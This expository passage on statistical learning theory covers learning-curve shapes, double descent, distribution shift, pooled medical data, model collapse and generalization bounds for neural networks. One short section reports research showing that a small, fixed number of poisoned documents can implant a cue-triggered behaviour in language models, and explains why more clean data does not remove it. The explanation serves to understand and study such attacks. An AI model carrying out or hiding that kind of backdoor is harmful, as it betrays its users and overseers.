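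Yan and colleagues measured how common these shapes are. LCDB 1.1 covers 28 learners and 265 tabular classification datasets, 72 of which come from a curated benchmark that leaves out overly easy ones. Five outer splits each set aside 10% of the data for testing. Within each outer split, five inner splits each set aside 10% of the remaining data for validation, which gives 25 measurements of the error at every training size. Within a split, each training set contains all the smaller ones. The project took about 600,000 hours of processor time.

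To test whether a curve rises, they find the two training sizes, not necessarily neighbours, between which the average error increases most. They then use a paired t-test, which compares the errors at the two sizes within each of the 25 splits, to check whether the increase is too consistent to be chance. Picking the largest of many increases makes a false alarm more likely, so they divide the 5% significance level by the number of pairs (a Bonferroni correction). A curve with 60 sizes has 1,770 pairs, so an increase counts only if chance would produce it less than about three times in 100,000. They use a similar test on triples of sizes to check for convexity, which means that each further example helps less than the one before.

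On unscaled data, 14.4% of the curves are significantly non-monotone or non-convex. This includes curves that never get worse, such as those that stay flat and then suddenly improve. Only the non-monotone curves, 10.4% of the total, show a learner getting worse with more data. About 4.7% of all curves peak and 7.8% dip. The test allows up to 5% false alarms, but the actual rate is probably lower because the Bonferroni correction is strict.

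The rates differ greatly between learners:

| Learner | Non-monotone or non-convex | Non-monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Support vector machine, radial kernel | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 14.7% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 27.9% | 21.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 32.5% |
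| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 47.9% |

Linear discriminant analysis fits a normal distribution to each class, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and has to invert that matrix. Small errors in the matrix's smallest eigenvalues become large errors in the inverse, which is the problem of weakly covered directions again. The method's learning curve peaks on 24.5% of the datasets, mostly where the number of examples is close to the number of features. The true rate may be higher, because the curves start at 16 examples and could miss peaks on the roughly 15% of curated datasets with fewer than 16 features. The sigmoid support vector machine's main problem is dipping, which occurs on 46% of the datasets.

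The multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, trains on small batches of examples, and at some training sizes the last batch contains only one or a few. With batches of 200, a training set of 201 leaves a single example over. These tiny batches disturb the training, so the peaks appear at the same training sizes on many datasets. They come from a quirk of the software, so we can learn little from them about neural networks in general.

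The highest rate, 60%, comes from a baseline that always predicts the most common class in the training set. Yan and colleagues exclude it from their analysis because it does no meaningful learning, so it doesn't affect the overall figure. On the curated datasets, about 74% of its curves are flat, and far more of them fail the convexity test than the monotonicity test. These failures probably occur because a paired test measures how consistent a difference is, not how large. The baseline makes nearly the same prediction in every split, so its error hardly varies, and even a negligible difference can count as significant.

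In *LCDB 1.0*, which describes an earlier version of the database, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) examined 20 learners and concluded that "the large majority of learning curves is, largely, well-behaved". They compared only neighbouring training sizes, which misses a slow rise in error over many steps, and their grid of sizes was four times coarser. When Yan and colleagues ran their own test on the older data, they found 8.1% of the curves non-monotone or non-convex. The two papers' conclusions are closer than they sound, since the 86% of curves that Yan and colleagues found well-behaved is also a large majority. The released dataset, *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, adds four more modern learners, including CatBoost and TabPFN, and about 15% of its curves are non-monotone or non-convex.

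Rescaling the features is standard practice, but it rarely helps. Mapping every feature to the range from 0 to 1 lowers the overall rate only from 14.4% to 14.2%. Standardising, which gives every feature a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, lowers it to 11.8%. A few learners do benefit. The ridge classifier's rate drops from 17.0% to 4.2% with 0-to-1 scaling but not with standardising, and the perceptron's drops from 27.9% to 16.6% with standardising. Linear discriminant analysis makes the same predictions whatever the scale, so its curves don't change. The rate for the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closest average, rises from 7.9% to 21.5% with 0-to-1 scaling.

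All the learners used the software's default settings, and Yan and colleagues leave open whether the rises would remain after tuning. The theorem on ridge regression suggests that many of the peaks would shrink. Some of the dips might also turn out to be temporary if the curves were extended.

Badly shaped curves also make it harder to plan data collection. Planners often fit a smooth formula to the first part of a curve to predict the rest. When Yan and colleagues fitted such formulas to the measured curves, the typical squared error was more than ten times as large for non-monotone curves as for monotone ones.

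### Deep networks

The best-known evidence that more data can hurt a deep network comes from *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 paper by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues. They trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate German into English. They varied the width of the network and trained each one for 80,000 steps on either 4,000 or 18,000 pairs of sentences. The larger training set gave a lower test loss at most widths, but a higher one across a range of intermediate widths.

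They explain this using effective model complexity, their term for the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. Test error tends to peak where this number is close to the sample size. More data lowers test error across model sizes but also moves the peak towards larger models, because fitting more sentence pairs requires a larger network. A network that could easily fit 4,000 pairs may barely fit 18,000, which puts it at the peak. In experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the two effects often cancelled out. For some network sizes, even four times as much data did not improve test error. Wrong training labels made the peaks higher, as noise does in least squares.

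These results concern a fixed network trained for a fixed, long time. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that double descent therefore has little practical importance. Practitioners usually stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and they regularise their networks in other ways, so double descent is no longer expected. The paper notes that it generally doesn't appear in large studies of how the error of language and image models changes with scale. It classes double descent as an edge case that is useful mainly for testing general theories of deep learning.

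I think this argument is right about peaking, because it matches the theory for ridge regression and because early stopping keeps a network from fitting its noisiest examples exactly. But it doesn't extend to dipping, because early stopping does not make the surrogate loss used in training agree with the loss used for evaluation.

Research in 2026 on the causes of double descent has mostly used plots against training time or model size. In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained three fully connected networks for at least 100,000 passes over the data. The largest network learned the correctly labelled images in the first 100 passes. It then fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000, then fell again even though the network still fitted the wrong labels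 (an example of benign overfitting). The network's signals from correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same category became increasingly different in the later layers. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this separation lets the network store the wrong labels without harming its other predictions. But separation can't be the whole explanation, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well and showed no second descent.

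Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trace much of the peak to the use of a single trained network. Near the peak, many networks fit the training data about equally well, and ordinary training returns just one. They compared such networks with an approximate Bayesian average, which combines the predictions of many networks sampled roughly in proportion to how plausible each one is given the data and a preference for small weights. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the single networks had a clear peak in test loss as their width increased, while the average had no pronounced peak.

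They then replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing can be learned from such data, so the best prediction gives each of the ten categories a probability of 10%, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Near the peak, the single networks had a loss of 8.66 because they made confident predictions based on random labels, while the average had a loss of 2.30. Averaging networks from ordinary training also helped, but with 20% wrong labels, the rise in error between two widths near the peak disappeared only with 32 or more networks.

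The same idea explains why tuned ridge regression has no peak in the least-squares example. If we assume beforehand that the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance S/d, then ridge regression with λ = dσ²/S gives the average of all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its plausibility given the data.

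## Extra data from a different source

The learning curves above apply when every added example comes from the same distribution as the cases the learner will face. This is often impossible to arrange. For example, a mail provider that runs out of labelled messages might buy some from another company, and a hospital might borrow another hospital's records. A difference between the distributions of the training data and the later cases is called distribution shift. Extra examples may still help under distribution shift, but the PAC guarantee no longer covers them.

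### A bound for two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a rule can do on a target distribution, which supplies the future cases, given its error on a different source distribution. For every rule h in a class H,

R_target(h) ≤ R_source(h) + Δ + λ.

Δ is the distance between the source and target distributions that rules in H can detect. Any two rules in H disagree on some share of source messages and some share of target messages, and Δ is the largest gap between those two shares over all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

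To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. If h mislabels a target message, then either h* mislabels it too or the two rules disagree on it. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree on target messages. That rate is at most Δ higher than the rate on source messages. On source messages, the rules disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

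Suppose a company trains a filter on mail from office accounts and then uses it for personal accounts. Each rule the filter can learn flags messages with at least k links, for some k.

| Links | Share of office mail | Office label | Share of personal mail | Personal label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | legitimate | 60% | legitimate |
| 1 | 10% | legitimate | 30% | spam |
| 2 | 30% | spam | 10% | spam |

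With enough office mail, ERM returns the rule "at least two links", which makes no errors on office mail. Δ is 20 percentage points, because the rules "at least one link" and "at least two links" disagree on 10% of office mail and 30% of personal mail. The best joint rule is "at least one link", which is wrong on 10% of office mail and on no personal mail, so λ is 10%. The bound is therefore 0 + 20 + 10 = 30%. This equals the filter's error on personal mail, since it passes all the spam with one link.

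More office mail can lower only the source error, because Δ and λ depend on the two distributions and on H, not on the sample size. In this example, more office mail makes the filter worse on personal mail. Suppose ERM returns the lowest threshold when several fit equally well. A small sample may contain no one-link message, and ERM then usually returns "at least one link", the perfect rule for personal mail. The expected error on personal mail rises from about 12% with five office messages to 20% with ten and 30% with 100.

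The company can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell office mail from personal mail. The better the classifier does, the further apart the distributions are. Estimating λ usually takes some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). Even if the distance is zero, λ can be large. For example, if both groups receive identical mail but only office workers bin newsletters, every rule is wrong about newsletters for one group or the other.

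A company that also has some labelled personal mail can minimise a weighted training error, with weight α on personal mail (the target) and 1 − α on office mail (the source). Office mail then reduces the sampling error, but the bound includes a penalty of 2(1 − α)(Δ + λ) that no amount of data removes. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of VC dimension 1,601 and Δ + λ = 0.715, values close to those in their experiments on Amazon reviews. With 1,000 target examples and 10,000 source examples, their formula gives α ≈ 0.27, so each target example counts almost four times as much as a source example. From about 3,130 target examples onward, the best α is 1, so the company should ignore the source data, even an infinite amount of it.

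### When a little helps and a lot hurts

The advice to ignore the source data comes from minimising an upper bound on the error, and the error itself can behave differently. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that a few examples from an off-target distribution can reduce the error, while many examples from the same distribution can increase it.

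Their simplest case is a classifier that sorts cases by a single measurement and puts its cut-off halfway between the averages of the two classes. The measurements in each class have standard deviation σ. In the off-target data, both classes lie higher by an amount b. If the learner treats n target examples and m off-target examples alike, the expected squared error of its cut-off is

σ²/(n + m) + (mb/(n + m))².

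The random scatter, σ²/(n + m), shrinks with every example of either kind. The squared bias grows with m, because the off-target examples pull the cut-off towards the wrong place. For n = 100, σ = 10 and b = 1.6, the formula gives:

| Off-target examples | Scatter | Squared bias | Total, equal weights | Total, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
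| 100 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.12 | 2.21 | 0.73 |

If all examples are weighted equally, adding about 25 off-target examples works best, and adding more than 64 is worse than adding none. The error rate follows the same pattern, but it changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point when the class averages are 10 apart. This is because the classes then overlap so much that even the best cut-off misclassifies 31% of cases.

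The last column shows the error when the learner knows which examples are off-target and weights them optimally. This error falls at every step, and giving the off-target data a small weight helps no matter how many target examples there are. In experiments with images, De Silva and colleagues found that the best weight on the target data was often very close to 1 but never exactly 1.

Those experiments used neural networks on standard image collections. In one, the target task was telling birds from cats in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the off-target data were rotated photographs of birds and cats. For small rotations, the error kept falling as the researchers added rotated images. For rotations of 60° and 135°, the error was higher with 20 rotated images per upright one than with a smaller number. But when the target was CIFAR-10 and the extra images came from ImageNet, a larger photo collection,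 the error fell throughout, though more slowly than with extra CIFAR-10 images. With many target examples, off-target data often gave no initial improvement and only raised the error.

De Silva and colleagues found that standard remedies did not prevent the rise when the learner didn't know which examples were off-target. They tried pretraining, tuning the training settings, and data augmentation, which adds cropped and flipped copies of the images. They also computed the 2010 bound for the cut-off example, but it was too high to be informative and did not reproduce the dip.

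### Pooled hospital records

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict which patients would die, using stays at the 12 largest hospitals in a US intensive-care database. They trained on 1,500 stays per hospital, tested on 400, and measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Adding one hospital's records to another's sometimes raised the AUC and sometimes lowered it. Records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

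To predict which records would help, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, much as one would estimate Δ. At hospital 199, logistic regression trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of records from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small, and at typical death rates of 5% to 10%, a test set of 400 patients contains only 20 to 40 deaths. The similarity score correlated only modestly (−0.30) with how well a model trained at one hospital did at another. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race did not correlate significantly with how well the model did.

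Pooling can also create a misleading pattern that neither dataset contains by itself. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public datasets, treating each dataset as one hospital. For each pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on both. The test images came from both hospitals, so the added data made the training set more like the test set. They split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the patient had the disease, and recorded accuracy on the worst group. Adding the other hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%). When they cut the pooled training set to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

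Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a shortcut. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC dataset and 1.3% of those in the NIH dataset. In the pooled data, MIMIC supplies 68% of the images but 92% of the pneumonia cases. X-rays carry traces of the scanner and the hospital's procedures that networks detect easily, so a network can lower its training error by giving every MIMIC image a higher probability of pneumonia. It then misses more pneumonia in NIH images and raises more false alarms in MIMIC images. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose in the groups where such a shortcut gives the right answer and fell in the others. Discarding images until the disease was equally common in the images from both hospitals often but not always helped.

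Worst-group accuracy is a strict measure, and it can fall while average accuracy rises. Some of the networks were also poor to begin with, since the median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%. But a hospital has good reason to use worst-group accuracy if it wants to avoid missing a disease in one group of patients.

### Correct examples chosen after seeing the sample

In the hospital studies, the added data came from a different population. But Larsen and colleagues showed, in the model described earlier, that an adversary who has seen the clean sample can raise the one-inclusion graph algorithm's expected error to 1/4 by adding only correctly labelled examples.

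Applied to mail, the construction has 2n equally active senders, each with a twin address that never sends any mail. H contains the true rule, which flags nothing, and, for each sender, a rule that flags that sender and its twin. The learner gets n messages and has to label a message from a sender it has not seen.

The one-inclusion algorithm builds a graph whose vertices are all the labellings that rules in H can give to the training messages and the new message together. An edge joins each pair of labellings that differ on exactly one message. The algorithm then directs the edges so that the largest number leaving any labelling is as small as possible. The direction of the edge between the two labellings that match the training labels but differ on the new message determines the prediction.

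On clean data, the all-legitimate labelling has an edge for every sender who appears once, because flagging that sender changes one label. It also has an edge for the new message. At most one of these many edges may point away from the all-legitimate labelling, so the edge for the new message probably points toward it, which gives the correct prediction. With 1,000 messages, the expected error is about 0.1%.

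The adversary now adds one legitimate message from the twin of each sender in the sample. Flagging a sender from the sample changes at least two labels, the sender's and the twin's, so all those edges disappear. Only the edge for the new message is left, and nothing determines its direction. If the learner picks a direction at random, it is wrong half the time. With 1,000 clean messages, its expected error rises from 0.1% to about 30%. An ERM learner's error on the same data would be at most 0.05%, because any rule that fits the data flags at most one of the 2,000 senders.

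Majority votes lose less, but they can still lose their advantage over plain ERM. On i.i.d. data they do better because rules fitted to separate blocks rarely make the same mistake. Larsen and colleagues give the adversary a marker input for each group of d ordinary inputs. The adversary finds d inputs missing from the sample and adds a few copies of their marker. Larsen and colleagues then pair the vote with an unfavorable ERM algorithm that, on seeing a marker, returns the rule that is wrong on exactly those d inputs. A few copies are enough to put the marker into most blocks, so most of the voters make the same mistake. The expected error rises from the order of d/n to d log(n/d)/n, which plain ERM already guarantees. Majority votes have the same flaw when ERM picks at random among the rules that fit the data.

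ERM keeps that guarantee because any rule that fits the enlarged sample also fits the clean one. This argument requires H to contain a perfect rule. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", and 90% of inputs have the label 1. If the adversary adds enough correctly labelled copies of an input whose label is 0, ERM returns "always 0", which is wrong on 90% of inputs.

An adversary that can't see the sample does no harm to the one-inclusion graph. In the mail example, the adversary would not know which twins to add. A message from the twin of an unseen sender eliminates the rule that flags that sender, which gives the learner the right answer. In the general proof, if the additions don't depend on the sample, each of the n clean messages is as likely as the new one to be the message the learner has to predict. The graph is the same whichever message that is, and its edges allow at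 most d mistakes over all n + 1 choices, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

Larsen and colleagues left open whether any learner could avoid the logarithmic factor. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports that Mehrotra has since answered this. For VC dimension 1, some learner still achieves a rate of 1/n, but for every dimension from 2 upward, there are classes on which every learner incurs the logarithmic factor. It remains open whether any learner's error tends to zero under such an adversary in learnable problems with many labels, where ERM is not guaranteed to learn.

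The penalty does not affect every class. Johny proves that a learner is immune if adding correct examples never makes it wrong on an input it previously got right. The conjunction learner for the ten-question filter is immune, because a correct example either removes a false requirement from its rule or changes nothing. For word-weight filters, Johny leaves open whether a learner can be both immune and optimal.

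### Text written by earlier models

Language models increasingly train on web text that earlier models produced. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation only on the output of the one before. After several generations the output had become repetitive nonsense, an effect they called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, because a finite sample of a model's output contains few of them, and the next model then makes them rarer still.

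Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this design throws away the original data, which few developers would do. In their experiments, models trained on the original data together with the output of all earlier generations did not collapse. They also proved that in linear regression the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

Estimating an average is a simpler task that shows the difference. Suppose the first model estimates the average from n real measurements, and each model then generates n artificial measurements for the next, centered on its own estimate and with the same spread as the real ones. If each model learns only from the latest batch, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size, so the tenth model's expected squared error is ten times the first's. If each model averages all the batches so far, including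 the real one, the tenth model's error is 1.55 times the first's, and the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first's.

Keeping the original data therefore prevents collapse, but the generated data still don't help. The tenth model is trained on ten times as many measurements as the first, but its error is 55% higher because the generated measurements contain no new information about the true average. Generated examples can be useful when something outside the model adds information, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

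### Poisoned examples

An attacker may also add false examples to make a model fail on a particular case. Theory usually measures such poisoning by the fraction η of the training set that the attacker controls. If H contains a perfect rule, the best achievable error on the attacked case grows in proportion to dη, where d is the VC dimension. *Agnostic Learning Under Targeted Poisoning* drops the assumption of a perfect rule and finds that the excess error grows roughly as √(dη). By either formula, a fixed number of false examples does less damage as the training set grows.

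In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in experiments that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to implant an unwanted behaviour in language models of different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text.

The two results are compatible because the formulas concern cases drawn from the clean distribution, while the implanted behaviour appears only in response to an unusual cue. Clean documents almost never contain the cue, so adding more of them gives the model almost no evidence against the behaviour. *Memorize*, the filter that stores old messages, has the same weakness. If the only stored message from some sender has a false label, the filter will mislabel that sender's next identical message, however many other messages it has stored. The experiments tested simple behaviours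 in models much smaller than the largest in use, so they don't establish that the number stays constant at every scale.

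## Distribution-free bounds and networks with more parameters than examples

A PAC bound is useful only when the sample is large compared with the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. Most neural networks are far from meeting this condition because they are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Many of these networks still predict well, even though the classical upper bounds on their error exceed 100%. Theorists call such bounds vacuous because no error rate can be higher than 100%.

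### The VC dimension of a neural network

A neural network passes its input through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of such a network with W parameters and L layers is at most of the order of W·L·log W. For almost any W and L, they also constructed a network whose VC dimension is at least of the order of W·L·log(W/L). Practical networks have few layers compared with their parameters, so the two bounds differ only by a constant factor.

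The VC dimension of a word-weight filter equals its number of parameters. A deep network can have a VC dimension many times its number of parameters, because one weight can store many labels. Suppose a network has to label mail from 1,000 senders on 20 subjects, and any of the 20,000 combinations could be spam. The network can store each sender's 20 labels as the binary digits of one weight. If the weight begins 0.101, subjects 1 and 3 are spam and subject 2 is not. The first layer picks out the sender's weight, and later layers strip off its digits until they reach the one for the subject. More layers can strip off more digits, so the VC dimension grows with depth as well as with the number of weights.

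A network with three hidden layers of 512 units that classifies the photographs in CIFAR-10 has 1,735,178 parameters in four layers, so d ≈ W·L·log W is about 100 million. If we ignore constant factors and treat the task as having only two categories, the agnostic bound on the excess error with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images is about √(d/n) = √2,000, or 4,500%. Reducing the bound to five percentage points would take about d/ε² = 40 billion images.

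The formula gives the VC dimension of the most flexible network of each size, so this particular network's may be lower. Even a sharper calculation would not make the bound useful, because of what happens when the labels are random.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10. They then replaced every training label with a random one of the ten categories and trained the same networks again with the same settings. These are the accuracies without any explicit regularisation:

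| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

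Inception and AlexNet are designed for images, and the other two networks are plain fully connected ones. Fitting random labels took only a few times longer than fitting true ones. The small networks could also fit images of pure noise. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories.

A distribution-free bound has to hold for every distribution D, including those with random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network has zero training error and 90% true error. Any bound on the gap between the two errors that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples must therefore be at least 90 percentage points, however it is proved. The bound is the same for true labels, where the actual gap is about 14 points, so it is uninformative.

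Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + k parameters can produce every possible labelling of any n different inputs of k numbers each. The network first combines each input into a single value, using k weights chosen to give all n inputs different values. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just below a different one of these values, so it outputs zero for every input with a smaller value. The output weights can then be set in order, starting with the smallest value. Each weight fits the label of one more input without changing the outputs for the earlier ones. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, 103,072 parameters are enough.

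Explicit regularisation helps a little, but most of the small Inception network's success doesn't depend on it. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, and randomly cropped images, its test accuracy rises from 85.8% to 89.1%. Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels but not Inception or the fully connected networks, so it doesn't reliably confine training to a small part of a network's class. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why an unseen preference for simple rules can't restore the classical argument either. If training could reach only a small, simple set of rules, random labels would have left a high training error.

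The two runs differed in their data. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) reproduce the effect in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* with a linear model of six weights and four training examples. In their "real" dataset, example i has its label, 1 or −1, in positions i and six, and zeros elsewhere. In their "random" dataset, position six is always zero. Gradient descent, starting from zero, fits both training sets perfectly. On the real data, all four examples push the sixth weight in the same direction, so it grows four times as fast as each of the first four weights and ends at 0.8, while they end at 0.2. For a fifth example built the same way, with its label in position five, the model predicts 0.8 times the correct label. On the random data, the first four weights end at 1 and the prediction for the fifth example is 0.

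The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) would also fit the real data perfectly but predict nothing about the fifth example. Gradient descent doesn't reach them. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that no guarantee of this behaviour can hold for every dataset, because it depends on whether the examples have something in common.

### Counting only the rules that training reaches

After 2016, theorists proved many bounds that replace the number of parameters with a property of the trained weights, such as their size or their distance from the random starting values. They hoped that uniform convergence would hold over the smaller class of networks in which this property is limited.

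Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, m. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every image, until each network classified 99% of the training images correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell as m^−0.43. But larger training sets moved the weights further from their starting values, and two published bounds that depend on quantities like this distance grew as m^0.68. With ten times as many images, the test error shrank by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of 4.8. Older bounds based on counting parameters do fall with more data, as 1/√m. The newer bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images.

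Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a linear example in which no choice of weight property gives a useful bound. Each example has a label y of 1 or −1 and two groups of features. The few signal features equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The remaining D features are normally distributed noise, unrelated to the label, with a squared length of about 32. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and predicts the sign of the sum. The weights start at zero, and each training example adds y times its features to them.

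Suppose there are 1,000 examples and a million noise features. The table gives the sum multiplied by the true label, so a positive value means a correct prediction.

| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example from D | 4 | random, typically between −1 and 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

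The classifier is wrong on about four in 100,000 new examples, because the noise in new examples barely overlaps with the noise stored in the weights. A training example matches its own stored noise, which adds 32 to its total. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and keep the signal and the labels, the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as probable as the original. For a uniform convergence bound, we can discard samples with a total probability of at most δ, but the bound must hold on all the others for every classifier in the class. The smallest useful class contains only the classifiers that the learner produces from the samples we keep. If δ is at most 1/4, the discarded samples and their reversed versions together have a probability of at most 1/2. The remaining probability, at least 1/2, belongs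 to samples that we keep together with their reversed versions. Nearly all of these samples produce a classifier with a true error below ε and an error of 100% on the reversed sample. The bound must therefore be at least 1 − ε, even though the gap between the classifier's error on its own training set and its true error is below ε.

This doesn't contradict the fundamental theorem, which holds for a fixed class as the sample grows. Here the number of noise features has to exceed the number of examples, so the sample is always too small for the class.

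Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. They trained it to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as 1/√m. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points.

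### Defences of uniform convergence

In the linear example, the bound fails because the classifier's error on the reversed sample is much higher than its true error. A guarantee has to rule out only the opposite case, a training error far below the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit both kinds of gap. They reply that existing techniques limit both, including those usually presented as one-sided, and that changing this is hard. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

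Two responses appeared in 2020. In one, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro required uniform convergence only for rules that make no errors on the sample. This excludes the problematic pairs in the linear example, because the classifier gets every point in the reversed sample wrong. For a noisy linear regression problem, they showed that this weaker requirement can explain why a rule that fits the noise exactly still predicts well.

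Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy instead applied uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the learned rule. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves only a few weights, and the classical bound for them is good. Nagarajan and Kolter had objected that this explains the altered classifier and not the original. Negrea and colleagues address this by separately bounding the difference between the two classifiers' true errors. That step requires knowledge of D, because the noise weights are harmless only if the noise in new examples is unrelated to the noise in the training examples.

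Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, derive a bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can fit random labels. For each hidden unit, they multiply the distance its incoming weights moved during training by the size of its outgoing weights, then add up the results. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the network's width, and in their experiments it stayed below 1 for heavily overparameterised networks. This is progress, but a bound below 1 can still be far above the actual error, and the result covers only networks with one hidden layer.

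### Why no bound is tight everywhere

A bound is tight if it is close to the true error. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any bound can be tight for all learners and all distributions when the sample is small compared with the class. They allowed the bound to use the training data and the learned rule in any way, so their answer is not limited to uniform convergence.

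In the ten-question spam filter, suppose that any labelling of the 1,024 sets of answers could be the true one, and that a learner returns a rule h that fits all 280 training messages. If the learner always returns h when it fits, and h happens to be the true rule, the error is zero. If the learner instead picked h at random from all the rules that fit, its predictions are only guesses on mail that the sample doesn't cover, so its error is about 38%. A formula that uses only the sample and the rule gives the same error estimate in both cases, so it must be off by at least 19 percentage points in one of them.

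In general, if the VC dimension is d and there are at most d/2 examples, any such formula is off by about 12.5 points or more for a large share of the combinations of learner and distribution. Testing the rule on held-out examples avoids this problem because it uses new data, but it only measures the error and doesn't explain it.

A bound could also take account of how the learner works, but Gastpar and colleagues proved that a learner that does well on certain distributions can't have a bound that is tight on all of them. Suppose each input is 100 random bits and the label is the parity of some of them. The learner gets 50 examples and prefers rules that use only the first 50 bits. In about 29% of samples, exactly one of these preferred rules fits, whatever the true rule is. If the true rule uses only the first 50 bits, the learner has found it and makes no errors. Otherwise its rule is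 wrong half the time. The training data can be the same in both cases, so even a complete description of the learner isn't enough to tell which one applies. For deterministic learners of this type with at least six examples, every formula for the error is off by at least 25 percentage points, with probability at least 32%, for some true rule.

These theorems do not imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Researchers can still obtain tight bounds by restricting the distributions or by making assumptions about the learner that rule out this kind of preference. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every bound for overparameterised models state which assumption it makes. They also concede that scholars disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover.

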